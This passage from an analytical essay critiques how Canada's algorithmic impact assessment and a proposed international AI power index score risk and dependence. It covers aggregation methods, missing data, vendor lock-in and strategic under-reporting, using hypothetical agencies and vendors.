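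The same objection applies to Canada's score, which counts harm to an ecosystem as impact but does not count officers' deference to the software. This is less of a problem for a government that assesses its own systems, because a legislature or ministry has the authority to decide which risks matter. The organisers of an international index have no such authority, but they could calculate the results under several definitions of power and publish them side by side, so readers could see which rankings change.

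The choice of indicators may narrow the definition further, because chips, revenue and staff are easier to count than means and degree. Kim and colleagues warn against reducing power to resources, but an index with good data on resources and poor data on everything else will mostly measure resources. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that indicators such as the number of press releases a company issues only roughly indicate its influence on the political agenda.

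A count of resources also doesn't show how easily an institution could stop using or replace its model. For example, two benefit departments might have the same model, budget and number of staff. One practises processing claims by hand every spring and could drop the model within two days. At the other, the officers who knew how to do this have retired, and replacing the model would take 14 months. The second department is therefore much more dependent on its vendor.

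Canada asks departments whether a non-automated alternative is "planned and available" in case the system is out of use for a long time. A department could answer yes because of a plan that nobody has tried. In Kim and colleagues' index, the cost of refusing could distinguish tested plans from untested ones if the experts chose a suitable indicator, such as how long it took to restore manual processing in the last drill.

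Adding up the dimensions can rank a tool that everyone ignores above one that changes decisions, even when every score is accurate. Suppose an index gives 0 to 10 points each for base, scope, domain and degree. A tool with excellent data that could affect many decisions about the whole population gets 9 for base, 8 for scope and 10 for domain, but 0 for degree because everyone ignores it. Its total is 27, while a tool that changes decisions and scores 6 on every dimension gets 24.

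Multiplying is sometimes better, because a degree of zero then makes the result zero. For decisions of the same kind, multiplying the degree by the number of decisions gives the number that depended on the system. The hypothetical bank's loan tool had a degree of 0.60 on 150 borderline files, so 90 loans depended on its recommendation. But multiplying cannot compare 90 loans with 90 prison sentences unless someone decides how many loans equal one prison sentence.

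### Missing data and reasons to score low

Canada's rule for unknown answers makes missing information look like low impact. An index of actors could instead make a very secretive company look typical. If Tamarack refused to disclose its prices and contracts, for example, the organisers might fill the gap with the average for similar companies. They could instead publish the highest and lowest values consistent with the evidence, or report the refusal itself as a result.

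Some gaps are harder to fill because the power leaves no record. If a ministry never proposes a rule because it expects technology companies to block it, researchers have no draft or vote to count. Bachrach and Baratz's nondecisions pose the same problem. Anonymous interviews with officials might uncover such cases, but officials would disagree about which rules they would have proposed.

Both instruments also give those they measure some control over the result. A Canadian department can lighten its duties by reporting less impact or more mitigation. Technology companies, universities and charities on an expert panel could favour indicators that make them look weaker. Anonymity protects experts from pressure, but does not stop them from promoting their own interests. The organisers could reduce this risk by publishing how each group voted on each indicator, without naming anyone. Once an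 indicator is in use, an actor may also lower its score without giving up any power, for example by issuing fewer press releases.

### A single number or a profile

Canada needs a single result so that its rules can assign duties by level. An official cannot decide from 65 separate answers whether a system requires an expert review. A single number is also easy to publish every year and to explain to voters. Kim and colleagues note that the Human Development Index helped widen a debate about national income to include health and education, which a long table of statistics might not have done.

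American authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index in a similar way when they review mergers. It adds the squares of companies' market shares, which are all in the same unit. A power index would combine dimensions that have no common unit, so its total would depend on weights that somebody chose.

A profile preserves information that people need to act. Two systems might both score 98 in Canada, one because it handles highly sensitive data and the other because its decisions are difficult to reverse. The first needs better security, and the second needs a quick and effective way to appeal. Family Benefits would learn more from seeing that Tamarack's power comes from a $6 million replacement cost than from a score of 7 out of 10. It could then train its own staff to maintain the model, or insist that the next contract include easier terms for leaving.

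Institutions can use both a number and a profile, since a number is most useful for triggering duties and a profile for comparing power. Canada could keep its four levels, with a minimum level for severe effects, and add a short profile of each system that lists the number of people affected, the measured degree and the time needed to work without it. The profiles would show that the Harbours model settles nearly every case but does little harm when it is wrong, while the Family Benefits model changes fewer decisions, but ones that matter far more.
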